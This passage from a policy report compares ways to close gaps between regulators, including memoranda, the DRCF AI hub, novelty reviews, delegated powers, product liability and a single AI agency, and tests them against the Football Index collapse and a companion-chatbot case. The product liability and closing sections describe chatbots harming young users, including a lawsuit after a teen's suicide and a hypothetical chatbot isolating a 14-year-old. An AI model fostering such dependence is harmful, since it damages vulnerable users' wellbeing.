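The EU rule of doubt is cheap to run and gives sellers little reason to blur categories. But it could force the maker of a harmless herbal capsule to pay for clinical trials. The EU's Court of Justice limited this risk in *Hecht-Pharma* (2009), a case about fermented rice capsules that contained a cholesterol-lowering substance. Germany had treated the capsules as a medicine. The court held that the rule applies only once there is scientific evidence that a product works as a medicine, so a regulator can't apply it to a product just because the product's effects are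 unknown.

National authorities can also disagree on how to classify a product. In 2013 the same court allowed Finland to classify a vaginal capsule containing live bacteria as a medicine, although other EU countries treated it as a medical device. A company may then have to prepare two sets of evidence for one product.

### Agreements between regulators

Two regulators can agree without legislation on how to handle a dispute. In the June 2021 memorandum that Sheehan examined, the FCA and the Gambling Commission promised only to deal with matters "in as timely a manner as possible". Under the current version, the FCA's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Gambling Commission and the Financial Conduct Authority* (2024), each regulator aims to respond within 10 working days, or to explain the delay and agree another date. If staff can't settle an issue, it goes to an executive director,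 then to the two chief executives, and finally to officials in the Treasury and the culture department.

The memorandum sets no dates for these later steps. The two departments become involved only if the regulators have not resolved the issue "within a reasonable time" and it raises questions of public policy. The Gambling Commission describes the memorandum as a statement of intent that binds neither side. The memorandum doesn't specify which regulator should protect customers while the dispute continues.

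Record-keeping has improved, but not completely. A regulator that declines a referral must now explain why in writing. The organiser of a meeting must circulate a draft note within five working days, but only if they have designated the meeting as "key". After the disputed phone call of February 2020, the FCA held five more meetings with the Commission about Football Index and apparently took no notes at any of them. An official who considered such meetings routine could still leave them unrecorded.

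Sheehan also noticed that staff at each regulator might try to pass responsibility to the other to reduce their own workload. He suggested that staff be appraised partly on whether they had helped the memorandum to work. This would give individual officials a reason to settle disputes, which an agreement between their employers may not do.

There is little public evidence about how well the new procedure works. It may not get much use, since a minister said in an answer published by Parallel Parliament after the review that only one company was still under both regulators.

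### The AI and Digital Hub

Britain's main digital regulators have tried advising companies jointly. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the FCA, Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the competition authority. In April 2024 it opened the AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot that gave free, informal advice to companies whose products fell under at least two of these regulators.

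DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports that the hub received 30 applications, answered nine in full and gave partial help to another 11 applicants. The hub aimed to give full responses within eight weeks, but accepted applications took 93 to 169 days. Every regulator involved had to approve each answer, and they differed in how much risk they would take. Some applicants also didn't know enough about the rules to ask a useful question.

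The pilot cost £1,269,248, or about £63,000 for each of the 20 companies it helped. The advice itself cost less, because the total includes setting up the service and a marketing campaign. Whittaker's *Cross-regulatory innovation support for AI* lists eight anonymised case studies that other companies could also learn from. One dealt with data protection, online safety and consumer law on a health discussion forum.

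An independent evaluation commissioned by the DRCF found that companies understood the rules better and felt more confident. One applicant said it would otherwise have launched without knowing which rules existed. The evaluators also thought the regulators had learned to work together, and recommended continuing the service on a slightly larger scale and adding short projects on particular topics. Interviews with about 20 small companies can show whether the advice was useful to them but not whether it prevented any harm, and companies that benefit from an unclear boundary have little reason to apply.

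In October 2025 the DRCF replaced the pilot with a Thematic Innovation Hub, which concentrates on one subject at a time, beginning with AI agents. By April 2026 the hub had held a webinar, policy sessions and two roundtables, according to DRCF (2026). Companies asked for consistent standards across regulators and for duties that depend on how independently an agent acts. They also suggested that an agent's authority should expire when its task ends. An agent asked to find someone a mortgage, for instance, would lose access to that person's finances once they had one.

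### Reviewing products because they are new

A regulator can also examine unfamiliar products more closely before anyone complains. Since the Football Index review, the Gambling Commission has considered a product's novelty when assessing risk, as the UK government (2021) announced.

This need not take many staff. Suppose a regulator has 2,000 licensed firms and 100 of them sell something unfamiliar. If a detailed review takes one person ten working days, reviewing those 100 would occupy between four and five people for a year. Reviewing all 2,000 would take about 90 people. The difficult part is identifying those 100 and noticing when one of the other 1,900 changes its product.

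The Gambling Commission also proposed in a consultation not to license gambling products that use words such as "stock", "share", "index" or "investment". Some respondents thought this amounted to a blanket ban, or doubted that it fitted the Commission's duty to permit gambling that meets its objectives. Others wanted the Commission to focus on the products themselves. They had a point, because if BetIndex had called its shares "player bets", customers would still have been exposed to the same fall in prices.

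### Extending the law by regulation

Sometimes the problem is that no regulator has power over a product. Parliament or Congress can let ministers or an agency extend a law without passing a new one, as section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does for AI services. This avoids waiting for a slot in the legislative timetable, but it can still be slow:

| Product | Start | End | Time taken |
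|---|---|---|---|
| Binary options | Treasury consults, March 2015 | FCA regulates them, January 2018 | Nearly 3 years |
| E-cigarettes | FDA announces a rule, April 2011 | Rule takes effect, August 2016 | Over 5 years |
| Buy-now-pay-later credit | Treasury promises to regulate, February 2021 | FCA oversight begins, July 2026 | Over 5 years |

In each case people could buy the product throughout. The transfer of binary options led to the FCA's ban in April 2019. The transfer may also have happened faster because Britain was putting an EU directive into national law at the time and could include binary options in the same legislation. Sports spread betting has stayed with the FCA, although the FCA questioned this in 2015. A power to extend the law has no effect until a minister uses it.

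Such powers also reduce democratic scrutiny. Legislators examine regulations less closely than bills and usually can't amend them, so a very broad power would let ministers decide for themselves which products to control.

### Product liability

Under product liability law, an injured person can sue a manufacturer over a defective product without first establishing which agency should have supervised it. The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* summarises law professor Catherine Sharkey's case for using this law as a backstop for AI. Regulators can't foresee every risk before a product launches. Lawsuits bring failures to light afterwards, and agencies can use that information to write better rules. Sharkey calls this an "information-forcing" function.

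Regulation can also block these lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state product liability claims over devices that had passed the FDA's full approval process. Devices cleared for their similarity to an older one don't get the same protection, because the FDA has not fully reviewed their safety and effectiveness. That was one reason more than 100,000 pelvic mesh claims could proceed in US courts. Sharkey would allow a lawsuit even over a fully approved product if the suit revealed a risk the FDA had not considered.

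The main drawback of litigation is that it comes after the injury, as it did for the women in the mesh cases. A settlement can then keep much of the evidence private. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

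The EU's new product liability rules expressly include software and apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury, but not purely financial losses, so they would not help a saver who followed a chatbot's bad advice about funds.

### A single AI agency

The British government's Regulatory Innovation Office says that a company with a general-purpose AI product may not know which regulator to approach, because its customers work in fields that different regulators oversee. One regulator for all AI would address this problem and would seem to prevent disputes over remits.

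But anyone creating a new AI agency would first have to define AI. AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* points out that if every company that develops an AI system internally is part of the market, then Walmart is an AI company. If only developers of the largest models count, the agency would miss a small model that gives dangerous medical advice. The agency would also need boundaries with existing ones. The FDA already regulates AI in medical devices, and the FTC polices deceptive claims about chatbots. Congress would have to transfer some of this work or make the agencies cooperate, which brings back the original problem of products that fall between regulators.

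Merging regulators would put both sides of a dispute over jurisdiction under the same boss, but gaps can still open between teams, as they did inside BaFin. Even the FDA, a single agency, needed a special office to divide products between its centres.

American courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, and they expect Congress to give clear authorization before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. The AI Now Institute therefore suggests that the statute creating an agency should expressly let it interpret unclear terms. Even then, a court might find that Congress had given away too much of its power.

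Another risk is capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that company fees fund 65 per cent of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and reports to companies on whether it met its deadlines. Leading AI companies are much richer than most drug makers, and there are fewer of them, so a fee-funded AI agency might depend heavily on a few firms.

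Rasser replies that having no agency can be worse. In his view, one company's unvalidated claim already determined what happened to another's product when Fable 5 was shut down in June 2026. He proposes an agency that would review only the security risks of frontier models, with safeguards against capture and legal powers designed for emergencies. This narrower remit would be easier to define, but the agency would have no reason to review most of the chatbots that people ask about chest pain or pensions.

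### How the remedies compare

Nobody has tested these remedies against one another, so the entries below are judgements about how each could address the three mechanisms behind most of the cases.

| Remedy | Unclear remits | Licences that don't follow the product | Reliance on the firm's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie-break rule | Strong, if at least one regime covers the product | Weak, unless changes require a new decision | Weak, because the firm supplies most of the facts |
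| Agreement between regulators | Moderate, but not binding | Some help, if they tell each other about changes | Some help, if they compare what the firm told each of them |
| Joint advice service | Helps firms that ask | Little effect | Little effect, because advice relies on the firm's account |
| Review of novel products | May reveal a dispute early | Strong, if repeated after launch | Strong, if staff examine the product itself |
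| Power to extend the law | Strong once used, but slow | Little effect | Depends on the new definition |
| Product liability | Works without a regulator | Covers the version that caused the injury | Courts can look at what the product did |
| Single AI agency | Fewer disputes within AI, but a new outer boundary | Depends on its powers | Depends on how the law defines AI |

### Would they have helped Football Index customers?

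The Commission first asked the FCA about Football Index on 29 May 2019 and waited 118 days for a substantive answer. Under the current memorandum, a reply would have been due by 12 June. The duty to explain a refusal in writing might also have prevented the misunderstanding of February 2020.

A British version of the FDA's deadline would have gone further. If the FCA had missed it, BetIndex's recommendation that the Commission regulate the whole product would have become final on 28 July 2019. The FCA's barrister also concluded, 22 months later, that no part of the product fell under the FCA's authority. Parliament would have had to create such a rule, since a missed deadline can't otherwise give the Commission power over a financial contract. A European-style rule of doubt might have assigned the product to the FCA instead, but only if the shares met the definition of a contract for differences,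 which the lawyers could not settle.

By mid-2019, though, the platform was already large, so a clear answer would have ended the argument about remits but not the Commission's fear of causing a run. The Commission might still have felt freer to stop new sign-ups or the launch of new footballers, and either step would have limited how many people later lost money.

A review triggered by the product's novelty could have taken place in 2015, when very few customers had money at stake. Commission staff looked at the website twice that August. If they had been asked to work out how an unfamiliar product made money, they would have been much more likely to notice the queue for selling shares. Such a review is the remedy most likely to have reduced the losses, though it would have depended on staff looking beyond an application that did not mention resale.

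The other remedies would have done little. A service set up like the AI and Digital Hub could not have advised BetIndex, because the Gambling Commission is not a DRCF member. Extending the law would probably have taken longer than the 21 months between the Commission's first question and the collapse. Product liability doesn't normally cover investment or gambling losses, and an insolvent company could not have paid large damages. A single regulator would have avoided the dispute, but the Commission was the only regulator involved until 2019 and still missed the change.

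### Would they help with a standalone chatbot?

In the earlier example, a 14-year-old in Britain gradually gives up her friends for a standalone chatbot that never produces anything illegal. A tie-break rule can't assign the chatbot to a regulator if no regime covers what it is doing. Better cooperation would not help much either. Ofcom could refer the case to the Information Commissioner's Office within days, but neither regulator has a clear duty to consider the relationship itself.

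A novelty review normally begins with a licence application, but the developer doesn't need a licence. Parliament could instead require developers to notify a regulator when they add a feature such as long-term memory or a simulated romantic partner. The regulator would then learn about the feature early, but it would still need the power to act. Frequent notices about trivial updates could also make the important ones easier to miss.

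Section 248 doesn't cover lawful conversations like these. Covering her case would require a broader power or a new law with duties designed for companion chatbots. A single AI agency could cover it if its statute included psychological harm, but not if its remit were limited to the security of frontier models.

She could already bring a product liability claim, but she would have to show that a defect in the chatbot caused an injury the law recognises. That would be difficult if her parents had noticed only that she had become lonelier.
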